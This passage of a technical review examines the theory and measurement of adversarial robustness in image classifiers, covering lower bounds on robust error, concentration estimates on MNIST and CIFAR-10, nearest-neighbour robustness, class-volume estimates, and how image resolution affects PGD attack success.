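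| Budget at which some error becomes unavoidable | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all training images | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, all training images | 0.106 | 1.41 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 budget, for comparison | 0.031 | 0.5 |

Just above these budgets the unavoidable error is tiny, since a single conflict costs one image out of 50,000 or 60,000.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, counting pairs is no longer enough, because the allowed perturbations of three images can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) therefore build a conflict hypergraph, which records every group of images from different classes that an attacker could move to a common point. In L2, a group qualifies if it fits inside a ball of radius ε.

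They also let the classifier answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. Each image then has a probability of being labelled correctly under the worst perturbation. Within any conflicting group, these probabilities add up to at most 1, because the classifier's label probabilities at the common point sum to 1. The best classifier maximises the average probability under these limits, and finding it is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

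Suppose images of a cat, a dog and a truck are all the same distance apart. If that distance is between 1.73ε and 2ε, an attacker with budget ε can move any two of the images to the same point, but not all three. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels at such a point is right half the time on every image under attack, while a deterministic classifier can be right on only one of the three. If the distance is below 1.73ε, the attacker can move all three images to the same point, and the best possible accuracy is one third with or without randomness. Randomness gives no such advantage when there are only two classes.

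These larger groups mattered little on real data. For the full CIFAR-10 training set at an L2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million conflicting groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the lower bound on error obtained from pairs alone. They also computed an upper bound on the best classifier's error, which nearly coincided with the lower bound at the budgets used in practice. The lowest possible error for all ten classes is therefore known quite precisely at those budgets, even though the exact calculation is too large to run.

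Trained models are far from this optimum. Dai and colleagues trained a network to tell planes, birds and ships apart, using 1,000 images per class and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its output within the budget. At a budget where the best possible error was close to zero, the network's error was not much better than 60%, compared with 67% for always answering "ship". They also reported the errors of the best models with certified robustness on a leaderboard. For CIFAR-10, these were 60% at an L2 budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2, and for MNIST, 27% at 1.52 and 44% at 2. Dai and colleagues give the optimum as zero in all four cases. Given the distances that Park and colleagues measured, it can be exactly zero only for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1, but the others are presumably small enough to round to zero.

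Other researchers have extended the transport approach to whole distributions. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives bounds that use the high-dimensional geometry of each class. A multi-class framework by Trillos and colleagues also covers continuous distributions, although Dai and colleagues note that its numerical results are approximate. Applying any such bound to photographs in general would require knowing how photographs are distributed.

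### From a sample to the whole class

All of these measurements describe particular collections of images, but a class such as "cat" includes every cat photograph that anyone could take. A sample of 50,000 images is extremely sparse in a high-dimensional space. If images varied in just 20 independent directions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour would take about a million times as many images. The distances measured in a dataset may therefore greatly overstate how far apart the classes are.

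The mean-brightness task used pure static, but the problem also arises for classes that are easy to tell apart. Bhagoji and colleagues found an exact solution for two Gaussian distributions, and their formula allows the comparison.

Suppose each image has 3,072 coordinates, each coordinate varies around its class average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two class averages are 1 apart in L2. The best classifier then makes only about 3 errors in 10 million on clean images. But at the standard L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can shift each class's distribution halfway towards the other, so that no classifier does better than chance. Distances measured in a sample would not reveal this. Among 30,000 images from each class, the closest pair with different labels would be about 7.3 apart, by a rough calculation, so the matching bound for the sample would stay at zero up to a budget of more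 than 3.6.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about entire classes and their measurements are about samples. They reply that none of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images came closer than 0.220 to a training image with another label. They argue that even if the classes do come close somewhere, such images must be too rare to show up in a test set, and high robust accuracy on that test set should be possible. The argument about rarity is sound for distances to the training images. If the test images are a fair sample, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images should fall within that distance of a differently labelled training image. But the argument still compares new images only with the same 50,000 training images, not with everything else in the other classes.

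This comparison can establish little, as an experiment in their appendix shows. They assigned random labels to the images and measured the distances again.

| Smallest L-infinity distance to a different label | True labels | Random labels | Twice the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, training to training | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, training to training | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10, test to training | 0.220 | 0.098 | 0.062 |

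CIFAR-10 passes the test even with random labels. The theorem then implies that some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust on those particular images, since it can memorise them. On new images with random labels, no classifier can be expected to be right more than 10% of the time. Passing the test therefore cannot show that a robust classifier exists for the classes as a whole.

Yang and colleagues take the drop in the minimum from 0.212 to 0.125 as evidence that images of the same class lie closer together than images of different classes. This is true of the very closest pairs, which are often near-copies of each other, but barely true of the typical image. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label is 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. The difference is larger for MNIST, where the averages are 0.990 and 0.902.

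A better argument for the separation of whole classes relies on the meaning of the labels rather than on samples. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, point out that researchers choose a budget so that the true label stays the same everywhere within it. If this holds for every image, the classes must be more than 2ε apart, because a point halfway between two closer images from different classes would need both labels. But it still has to be shown that people's labels stay fixed around every natural image, including the ambiguous ones, and distances between dataset images can't show this.

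### What nearest-neighbour classifiers achieve

Building the classifier in the separation proof requires knowing every member of every class. With only a training set, the obvious substitute is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the closest training image. Hagai and Weiss work out how robust it is. Suppose the nearest training image of the correct class is at distance a, and the nearest of any other class is farther away, at distance b. A perturbation of size t can increase a by at most t and decrease b by at most t, so no perturbation smaller than (b − a)/2 changes the assigned label.

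For a training image, a is zero, so the image is safe up to half the distance to the nearest image of another class. For a new image, the safe distance depends on the gap between a and b. As the training set grows, a shrinks towards zero, so if the classes are separated, the classifier eventually becomes as robust on new images as the theorem guarantees. According to an analysis by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, cited by Hagai and Weiss, the robust accuracy of the nearest-neighbour rule instead approaches zero if the classes overlap, but a vote among many neighbours can do as well as the best possible classifier.

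Real training sets are far from large enough for this. Park and colleagues measured the rule's accuracy on clean test images, without any attack.

| Clean test accuracy of nearest neighbour | Using L2 distance | Using L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 18% | 5% |

For 82% of CIFAR-10 test images, the nearest training image in L-infinity distance has a different label. The classes look well separated in this norm because the nearest training image from another class is far away, but the nearest one from the same class is usually even farther.

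Contrary to Yang and colleagues, Park and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is intrinsic to pixel space. They argue that classes must be clustered as well as separated, with images of the same class closer to each other than to any other class. This condition guarantees that the nearest-neighbour rule makes no mistakes, but it is far stricter than necessary. In MNIST, every digit has two images at least 13.9 apart, nearly six times the smallest distance between different digits, yet the rule is still right 97% of the time. The poor results on CIFAR-10 show that pixel distance to 50,000 examples is a bad guide to what a photograph contains, but a robust classifier could still exist because it can use something other than pixel distance.

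Hagai and Weiss tested the rule under attack on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, using L2 distance to find the neighbours. They compared it with TRADES networks trained against L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, and used the best of up to 600 settings for each pair. The figures are averages over the pairs.

| | Nearest neighbour | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test images | 75% | 93% |
| Test images, L-infinity 8/255 | 59% | 73% |
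| Test images, L2 1.74 | 53% | 28% |
| Training images, L-infinity 8/255 | 100% | 75% |
| Training images, L2 1.74 | 100% | 29% |

On the training images, nearest neighbour achieves what the separation theorem shows is possible. The networks fall well short, even though they were trained on these images. Nearest neighbour also takes only a fraction of a second to set up, while a TRADES network takes about two hours to train. Its 100% score at the L2 budget must be rounded, because the closest pair of images in the dataset is only 2.83 apart. In a second experiment, Hagai and Weiss tested 69 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, all designed for the L-infinity budget, and nearest neighbour beat almost all of them at the L2 budget of 1.74.

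The test results are less impressive than they look. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust accuracy of 50% at any budget, so 53% is only slightly better and the networks' 28% is much worse. The L2 budget is also about three and a half times the standard one. The L-infinity result is more informative. Nearest neighbour loses only about a fifth of its correct answers to that attack, and most of its failures are images it gets wrong even without an attack. Hagai and Weiss do not recommend using nearest neighbour on raw pixels, and suggest measuring distances between features in which images of the same class lie closer together. That would help only if small changes to the pixels also make small changes to the features.

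## Whether real images meet the theorems' assumptions

The error-region theorems guarantee nearby mistakes only if the data are concentrated, and the density-bound theorem needs each class to fill a sizable part of the cube. Researchers have tested both assumptions on image datasets and found that photographs fall far short of meeting them.

### Estimating concentration from a sample

Suppose that when sets containing at least a share α of images are expanded by ε, the smallest share any of them then contains is 20%. The error region of a classifier with an error rate of at least α is one of these sets, so at least 20% of images lie within ε of an error. The classifier can therefore withstand attacks of size ε on at most 80% of images. This upper limit is the intrinsic robustness of the family of all such classifiers.

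Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate this number for a real dataset. The distribution of photographs is unknown, so they count images in a sample. They also can't search every possible set, so they consider only sets with simple shapes. More flexible sets can be shaped to fit between the particular images in the sample, and when they tried sets defined by a neural network, the results did not carry over to new images. For unions of boxes or balls, they prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of shapes grows, as long as the sample grows much faster.

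Their search for L-infinity has four steps:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour, so that images in dense clusters come first.
2. Sort the densest images into groups and enclose each group in a box.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region.
4. Adjust the number of boxes and the share of images inside them until the region holds at least α and its expansion holds as little as possible.

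An error in a dense cluster has many neighbours, so the most robust error region should consist of outlying images. For L2, the error region itself is built from balls, added one at a time.

With 40 boxes on CIFAR-10, they found a region that held 5.9% of test images and grew to 18.1% at the standard budget of 8/255. A classifier with that error region would have a robust accuracy of about 82%. For comparison with a leading adversarially trained network, they found a second region that grew from 14.2% to 29.2%. The network's error rate rose from 12.7% on clean images to 53% under attack. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, the difference was much smaller, 8.3% for the region and 10.7% for the network. They suggested that this network was already close to the limit.

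The L2 regions expanded even less. At a budget of 0.49, one CIFAR-10 region grew from 5.1% to 5.8%. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is "not the sole reason" for the vulnerability of existing classifiers.

Apart from sampling error, a search of this kind can only underestimate intrinsic robustness, because it may miss the error region that expands least. The classifier is also hypothetical. It is wrong everywhere inside the region and right everywhere outside it, and nobody has a method for training it.

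### A better search with a simpler shape

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, used half-spaces to find regions that expand far less. A half-space is the set of images on one side of a flat surface, where a weighted sum of the coordinates falls below a threshold. Expanding a half-space only moves the threshold, so they can compute the expansion exactly.

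For some Gaussian distributions, half-spaces are also known to gain the least probability when expanded, among sets that start with equal probability. If the coordinates are independent with equal variance, the half-space that gains the least under L-infinity expansion depends on a single coordinate, like the single-pixel rule for the whole cube.

For real images, the algorithm starts from the dataset's principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the images vary along them. It tries each component as a set of weights, raises the weights to various powers, and sets the threshold so that the half-space holds the required share of images. It then keeps the half-space that expands least.

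The half-space search was first tested on a problem with a known answer, using 30,000 points from a Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions. When a set holding 5% of the points is expanded by an L-infinity budget of 1, the expanded set must hold at least 26.0%. The half-space search found a set that expanded to 26.4%, while the earlier box method found one that expanded to 89.8%. The box method's estimates for real images were also far too pessimistic.

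| | L-infinity budget | Box region, before and after expansion | Half-space, before and after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.2% → 3.6% | 1.2% → 1.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% → 7.2% | 1.3% → 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 6.1% → 13.7% | 5.2% → 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.9% → 18.1% | 5.2% → 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.3% → 28.8% | 5.2% → 7.3% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.8% → 10.2% | 5.2% → 5.6% |

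At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, intrinsic robustness is therefore at least 93.7% for classifiers with an error rate of about 5%. Clean errors count as failures, so the ceiling is about 95% even without concentration, which lowers it by about one percentage point at most. The MNIST result is also evidence against the earlier suggestion that a network failing on 10.7% of images was near the limit.

A simple case shows why a set of misclassified photographs expands so little under attack. Suppose mean brightness follows a bell curve across photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and a classifier is wrong on exactly the darkest 5%. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower an image's mean brightness by 0.031, about a quarter of a standard deviation, so 8% of photographs are either already misclassified or can be made so. For static at CIFAR-10 size, the standard deviation is only 0.005, so the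 same attack covers six standard deviations and can cause errors on practically every image.

The published estimates only cover images up to 32 by 32 pixels, but this argument does not depend on resolution. Enlarging a photograph does not change its mean brightness, and a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3 at 224 by 224 pixels changes mean brightness by less than 0.008. As long as photographs vary in brightness as much as they do, no theorem about every imperfect classifier can guarantee that most photographs have errors nearby. Brightness also varies among photographs of cats, so the argument applies within a class as well as to a whole dataset.

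### Errors where people disagree

It would be odd for a classifier's mistakes to be the darkest 5% of photographs. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that concentration ignores labels. Shuffling a dataset's labels would make the task impossible to learn but leave the concentration unchanged.

Two bell-curve classes illustrate the problem. Suppose they differ in one direction, with centres at −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the true label changes at zero. The error region that expands least is the outer tail of one class. If it holds 1% of all inputs, a budget of 0.5 expands it to 3.0%. But any sensible method gets these inputs right, because they are the furthest from the other class. A learner is more likely to misplace its boundary slightly, for example at 0.18 instead of zero. This also produces errors on 1% of inputs,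 but they lie between the classes, where the same budget expands the error region to 7.5%.

To describe where real classifiers go wrong, Zhang and Evans define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of people who chose its dataset label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

If everyone agrees with the dataset's label, the value is 0. If the dataset labels a picture "cat" and 90% of people agree while 8% call it a dog, the value is 0.18. The value is 1 if people split evenly between cat and dog, and 2 if everyone calls it a dog.

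The uncertainty scores come from CIFAR-10H, in which multiple people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. The images that leading robust models misclassify average between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. As a model becomes more accurate during training, the average uncertainty of the images it still misclassifies rises.

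Zhang and Evans then repeated the search for the least-expanding region, but required an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. This requirement lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to 82% at 8/255 and a clean error rate of 8%. The best model at the time had a robust accuracy of 66% with a similar clean error rate. Clean errors account for 8 of the 34 percentage points it lost, concentration for about 2 and the label constraint for another 8, which leaves 16 unexplained.

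The effect depends strongly on the setting. With a clean error rate of about 5%, the constraint lowers the limit at a budget of 8/255 only from 92.4% to 91.0%. At the same error rate in L2, it lowers the limit from 93.5% to 91.7% at a budget of 0.5, and from 91.8% to 82.9% at a budget of 1.5.

Zhang and Evans overstate their result when they describe 82% as about the most one can hope for at that error rate. They again search over boxes, fitted to 5,000 images, and a better search could raise the figure, as searching over half-spaces did for the unconstrained estimates. The limit also applies only to classifiers whose mistakes resemble those of current models. Still, considering where a classifier is likely to err is better than assuming it makes whichever mistakes allow the most robustness.

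Ambiguous images themselves are a small part of the problem. When Zhang and Evans let a robust model decline to answer on the 2% of images with the highest label uncertainty, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The rise would have been 1.2 points if the model had been failing on all of these images, so it had been failing on most of them, but they made up only about 4% of all its failures. If label uncertainty explains more of the failures than this, it must be because clear images lie close to ambiguous ones.

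### What a robust classifier requires of the data

A robust classifier also requires the data to be localized, meaning that they fill very little of the available space. The proof in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* scales all inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1, with enough room around the data that no perturbation leaves the ball.

1. Suppose a classifier fails on at most a share δ of inputs at an L2 budget of ε. Failure rates average out over the classes, so at least one class has a rate of δ or less.
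2. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to this class. A point in A is safe only if everything within ε of it is also in A. The safe points therefore form a smaller region, which is A with a layer of thickness ε removed.
3. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a lower bound on how much volume a set gains when it expands by ε. Applied to the smaller region, it shows that the volume of the safe points is at most (1 − ε)^d times the volume of A.

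At least 1 − δ of the class must therefore lie in this small region.

For actual pixel budgets, the requirement is much weaker than it sounds. The smallest ball containing the cube of CIFAR-10-size images has a radius of 27.7. Dividing a budget of 0.5 by this radius gives an ε of 0.018, and the safe points then fill less than one part in 10^24 of A. But the ball has about 10^966 times the volume of the cube, so a set can fill a tiny fraction of the ball and still be as large as the whole cube. The theorem therefore restricts a class within the cube only if A is small to begin with.

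Localized classes can still overlap, so the paper adds a separation condition. Each class must have a core that holds at least 1 − δ of its images, and at most a fraction γ of its images may lie within 2ε of another class's core. A classifier can then give each core's label to every point within ε of that core, except points within ε of more than one core. Its robust error is at most δ + γ. For example, if each core holds 99% of its class and 2% of each class lies within 2ε of another core, robust accuracy is at least 97%.

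This extends the argument for r-separated classes to classes with exceptions. The proof relies only on the separation between the cores, not on their volume. In high dimensions, however, classes that fill much of the space can hardly be separated.

One of the paper's examples places two equally common classes on a sphere of radius 1. The first class lies within 0.1 of a point P, measured along the surface, with all distances in that range equally likely. The second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary at the edge of the first class is accurate and fairly robust. With a budget of 0.01, an attacker can push a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second across the boundary, so robust accuracy is about 95%.

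In high dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies near the equator, about 1.57 from P. With d = 3,072, a boundary 0.8 from P therefore does far better, leaving almost every point of both classes safe at a budget of 0.7. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the sphere does not rule this out because the density of the first class is unbounded at P.

Robustness is possible even if the classes intersect. In another example, each class fills a thin sheet through the middle of a cube with sides of length 2, and the two sheets cross at right angles. If the sheets are 0.01 thick, there is a classifier that fails on at most 2.5% of points at an L2 budget of 0.01, however many dimensions the cube has. The failures occur in the small part of each sheet near the crossing.

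### Measuring how much of the cube a class fills

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published volume estimates for real image classes at several resolutions. They used three datasets: VegSeed, with photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, where the classes are ten AI image generators. They shrank the same pictures to different sizes to vary d without changing the subject matter.

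For each class, they computed the principal components and drew the smallest box along those directions that contained every image in the sample. The volume of the box is the product of its sides. They report it as an exponent λ, defined so that

volume = e^(−λd).

An exponent of zero means the box is as large as the cube. An exponent of 1.53 means the geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−1.53), or about 0.22. The average exponent rose with resolution in every dataset.

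| Average exponent across classes | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| Root-mean-square change at which the density-bound theorem starts to apply to Food-30 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The last row follows from the density-bound formula. A class inside a box of volume V has a density bound U of at least 1/V, so the most favourable value for the theorem is U = e^(λd). Let γ be the mean squared distortion, so that ε² = γd. The theorem's upper limit on the safe share of a class is then

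e^(λd − πγd) / (2πε).

This falls below 100% only when γ exceeds about λ/π. For Food-30 at 64 by 64 pixels, λ/π is 0.49, and its square root is 0.70. The theorem therefore guarantees an adversarial example only if the attacker can change the coordinates by more than about 70% of the full pixel range, in root-mean-square terms. The corresponding L2 budget is 77, in a cube whose opposite corners are 111 apart.

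A root-mean-square change of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no theorem is needed to show that changes this large can defeat a classifier. Every threshold in the last row is above 0.5, so the theorem adds nothing for an average Food-30 class at any of these resolutions. The attacks in the same study typically needed root-mean-square changes of only 0.001 to 0.01.

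### How far to trust the volumes

The main weakness is the small number of original pictures. Food-30 has 500 pictures per class, and 500 points span at most 499 directions, so a box around them has no volume in a space with thousands of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made 60 altered copies of each Food-30 picture by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They made 100 copies per picture for VegSeed and 36 for ResynthDB, which gave every class at least 30,000 images.

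At 96 by 96 pixels, d is 27,648, so about 98% of the box's sides would have zero length without the altered copies. The lengths of those sides reflect how rotation and compression change a picture of pizza more than how pizzas differ. The researchers describe the copies as mainly a numerical device and do not claim that they represent the true distribution.

A sample only slightly larger than d also makes the smallest sides too short. By a standard formula for Gaussian data, this would add about 0.03 to the exponent at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.39 at 96 by 96, even if all 30,000 images were independent. This effect would account for about a quarter of the rise for Food-30, and near-copies of 500 pictures probably make it larger. Some of the rise should be real, since the extra coordinates at higher resolutions mostly record fine detail, which varies little. But the claim that volume shrinks faster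 than exponentially with d depends on this rise, so it is less certain than the finding that the volumes are small.

The box is a crude outline of a class. It leaves out unseen images beyond the sample's range, which makes the class look too small, but it also includes corners where no image of the class would fall, which makes the class look too large. For example, by a rough calculation, 30,000 images of static would produce a box with sides of about 2.3 and a negative exponent, because a box that is not aligned with the cube has to extend outside it.

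None of these errors could be large enough for the density-bound theorem to apply. At a mean squared distortion of 0.0001, the theorem requires an exponent below 0.0003, which means box sides averaging at least 99.97% of the pixel range. The estimate for Food-30 at 64 by 64 pixels would have to be about 5,000 times too high for the true exponent to meet this requirement.

Small volumes do not show that the classes are separate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also drew boxes around random samples from each whole dataset, and these were larger than the average class box. For Food-30 at 64 by 64 pixels, the exponent was 1.26 for the whole dataset and 1.53 for the average class. But the mixed samples came from 15,000 original pictures, compared with 500 for each class, and that variety alone could have made the box larger. A fairer comparison would use 500 pictures chosen at random from all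 30 dishes. Even a clear difference in size would not show whether the class boxes overlap, and the researchers consider the full separation condition generally intractable to check on real images.

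## Experiments on trained models: resolution and attained robustness

The impossibility theorems guarantee almost nothing for photographs, but trained networks are fragile anyway, and many researchers believe that larger images make them more fragile. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by enlarging the 28 by 28 MNIST digits to 56 by 56 and 112 by 112 pixels without adding detail. They copied each pixel into a square block of identical pixels.

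### Enlarged digits

They proved that the best L2 robustness any classifier could have on the enlarged digits is the original limit multiplied by the enlargement. For a doubling in size, the proof has two halves:

1. Take any classifier for small digits. To label a large digit, average each block of four pixels and give the result to the small classifier. Averaging at least halves the L2 norm of a perturbation, so if the small classifier withstands a norm of 1 on some digit, the new one withstands 2.
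2. Take any classifier for large digits. To label a small digit, copy each pixel into a block of four and give the result to the large classifier. Copying exactly doubles the norm, so if the large classifier withstands 2, the new one withstands 1.

The best possible robust accuracy is therefore the same at a budget of 1 on the small digits as at a budget of 2 on the large ones. Both budgets have the same mean squared distortion, so the limit for a given mean squared distortion does not change when d quadruples.

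Ordinary networks did not follow this rule. Shafahi and colleagues changed only the fully connected layer to fit the larger input and trained without any defence. The networks trained on enlarged digits failed at smaller L2 norms than the network trained on the originals, although the limit for enlarged digits is two or four times as high. Since vulnerability rose with d while no limit tightened, the cause had to be the training.

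With adversarial training, the expected pattern returned. The curve of failures against the budget was twice as wide at 56 pixels as at 28, and doubled again at 112. Each curve stayed low up to a threshold and then climbed steeply, much as the density-bound theorem's guarantee does. Shafahi and colleagues therefore suspect that the adversarially trained networks were close to the fundamental limit on robustness. The doubling is weak evidence, because a mediocre classifier would show it too if training produced the same rule on large digits as on small ones. Prescott and colleagues' half-space estimates, which are for L-infinity, also put the limit from concentration on MNIST far above the robustness that networks achieve.

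In their last comparison, Shafahi and colleagues keep d nearly constant and change the images. MNIST enlarged to 56 by 56 has 3,136 coordinates and CIFAR-10 has 3,072, and both have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute at least part of the difference to the theoretical limits on robustness, reasoning that photographs vary more than digits and so have a lower density bound.

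Distances within the datasets offer some support for this. Doubling the size of the digits doubles the smallest L2 distance between differently labelled images from 2.40 to 4.80, whereas the smallest in CIFAR-10 is 2.83. Errors on the training images become unavoidable at half the smallest distance, which is 2.40 for the enlarged digits and 1.41 for CIFAR-10. Both budgets are well above those at which CIFAR-10 networks fail, so most of the difference between the networks must have other causes. The comparison does show that the dimension d alone predicts very little.

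### The same photographs at four sizes

Copied pixels add no detail, unlike the extra pixels of a real photograph, so in their June 2026 study Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank images instead of enlarging them. They reduced pictures from VegSeed (seeds), Food-30 (food) and ResynthDB (AI-generated images) to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side.

The experiments used four architectures. MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50 were convolutional networks pretrained to classify ImageNet. The fourth was CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web, with a small new classifier on top. Each architecture had four versions: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, one that first compressed its input as a JPEG, and one that first ran its input through a denoising network. This gave 16 models for each combination of dataset and size,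 and 192 in all.

The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that most increases the network's error. For the most robust model at each size, the table gives the mean squared distortion within which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images that the model had labelled correctly, followed by the corresponding L2 norm.

| Most robust model at each size | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
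|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 12,288 | 49,152 | 196,608 | 480,000 |
| Food-30, mean squared distortion (millionths) | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| VegSeed, the same | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| ResynthDB, the same | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Food-30, L2 norm | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| VegSeed, L2 norm | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 |
| ResynthDB, L2 norm | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.22 |

From the smallest size to the largest, the distortion fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become steadily easier to make as d grows, and call this a curse of dimensionality.

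Measured in plain L2, the same results show the opposite trend. The norm needed on Food-30 rose from 2.0 to 5.2, and even on ResynthDB it ended slightly higher than it began. The growth on Food-30 was 2.65-fold, roughly the square root of the growth in the image's side, which puts it between two simple cases. If the large pictures were only pixel copies of the small ones, fooling the best possible classifier would take the same distortion at every size, and the L2 norm would grow 6.25-fold, in proportion to the side. For the mean-brightness rule on static, the L2 norm stays constant and the distortion falls 39-fold.

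Whether larger images are easier to attack therefore depends on the measure. For a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, distortion is closer than the L2 norm to what a person would notice. The Food-30 figures correspond to a root-mean-square change of 4.5 grey levels at 64 pixels and 1.9 at 400, so by that measure the networks became more fragile. But fooling each of the 16 Food-30 models took a larger L2 norm at 400 pixels than at 64, so the decision boundary did not move closer to the photographs in L2 distance. On ResynthDB, seven of the 16 models, all MobileNets or ResNets, could be fooled with a smaller norm at 400 pixels. The required norm fell from 0.93 to 0.32 for the adversarially trained MobileNet, which was the most robust model there at 64 pixels.

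### Is the fall in distortion unavoidable?

Feature squeezing, the first half of the proof for enlarged digits, also applies to these photographs. A classifier that averaged a 256-pixel Food-30 picture down to 64 pixels and then used the 64-pixel network should withstand a distortion of about 7.9 (4 × 1.97), compared with 4.1 for the network trained on 256-pixel pictures. The figure is approximate because the study shrank its pictures by interpolation rather than averaging. Fooling the most robust classifier for large pictures therefore takes at least as much distortion as fooling one for small pictures, and the measured fall is a property of the networks that people trained.

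However, the models for smaller images typically had lower clean accuracy, so at very small budgets the models for larger images could still classify more images correctly overall. The fine detail that makes a network more accurate may also give an attacker more to manipulate. This would fit ResynthDB, where telling one image generator from another probably depends on subtle traces. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise suggest that higher dimension reduces robustness more where the classifier relies on weak cues. They leave open whether the cause is geometry, the distribution of images or the design of the networks.

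Training method mattered more than image size. A ResNet-50 trained adversarially on 400-pixel Food-30 images withstood about four times as much distortion as one trained ordinarily on 64-pixel images. The headline ratios also mix architectures, since the most robust model could differ by image size. On VegSeed, it was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other sizes. For the ResNet-50 alone, the fall in robustness was 5.6-fold rather than 15-fold.

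The CLIP models are a more complicated case because their encoder resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. The encoder's input size never changed, yet the ordinary CLIP model on Food-30 still lost robustness, with a 6.5-fold fall in distortion. If the attack altered the picture before this resizing, a likely reason is that an attacker who controls only 64 by 64 pixels can produce only smooth patterns in the enlarged version, while one who controls 400 by 400 can produce nearly any pattern the encoder could receive. On this account, robustness depends on the number of coordinates the attacker controls.

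### The training budget and the strength of the attack

The adversarial training in this study had a nominal L2 budget of 1,000. Opposite corners of the cube are only 693 apart for the largest images, so the limit never applied. The attack took up to 200 steps with a step size of 0.01 and stopped as soon as the network made a mistake. In the usual form of adversarial training, the attack uses all of a small fixed budget to make the network as wrong as possible. In this study, the training images ended up barely across the decision boundary, and the networks were not trained to withstand perturbations of any particular size, so their results are hard to compare with those on a leaderboard.

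The training recipe may also have given an advantage to networks trained on small images. If the step size is an L2 length, as is common for this attack, 200 steps can move an image by at most 2 at any resolution. Spread evenly, that is 4.6 grey levels per coordinate at 64 pixels but 0.7 at 400, so the networks for large images would have trained on much fainter changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinarily trained networks also lost robustness as resolution rose. The distortion for one of them, a ResNet-50 on Food-30, fell nearly 8-fold.

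In evaluation, the attack took up to 5,000 steps, with a step size tuned to keep the perturbations small. Like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, since it may miss a closer point across the boundary. Croce and colleagues give a small demonstration on their software page, using 50 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255. A model classified 29 of the images (58%) correctly under a basic PGD attack, and two stronger attacks reduced this to 26 (52%).

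Errors of this kind would not affect the comparison between resolutions if the attack overshot by the same proportion at every size, but nobody has checked that it does. The doubt is greatest for defences that alter the input. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers off, which removes the gradient the attack needs. The most robust ResynthDB model at 400 pixels was a CLIP model with JPEG compression, so its figure may partly reflect a weak attack.

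### Attacks that choose the wrong label

So far, any wrong label has counted as a success, but a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "pizza" for a picture of macarons. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that this requirement makes an attack only slightly harder in high dimensions, provided that the density of the source class is bounded and every label covers at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube, however large d becomes.

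The proof expands the target region in two stages. Expanding it by

ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀) / π)

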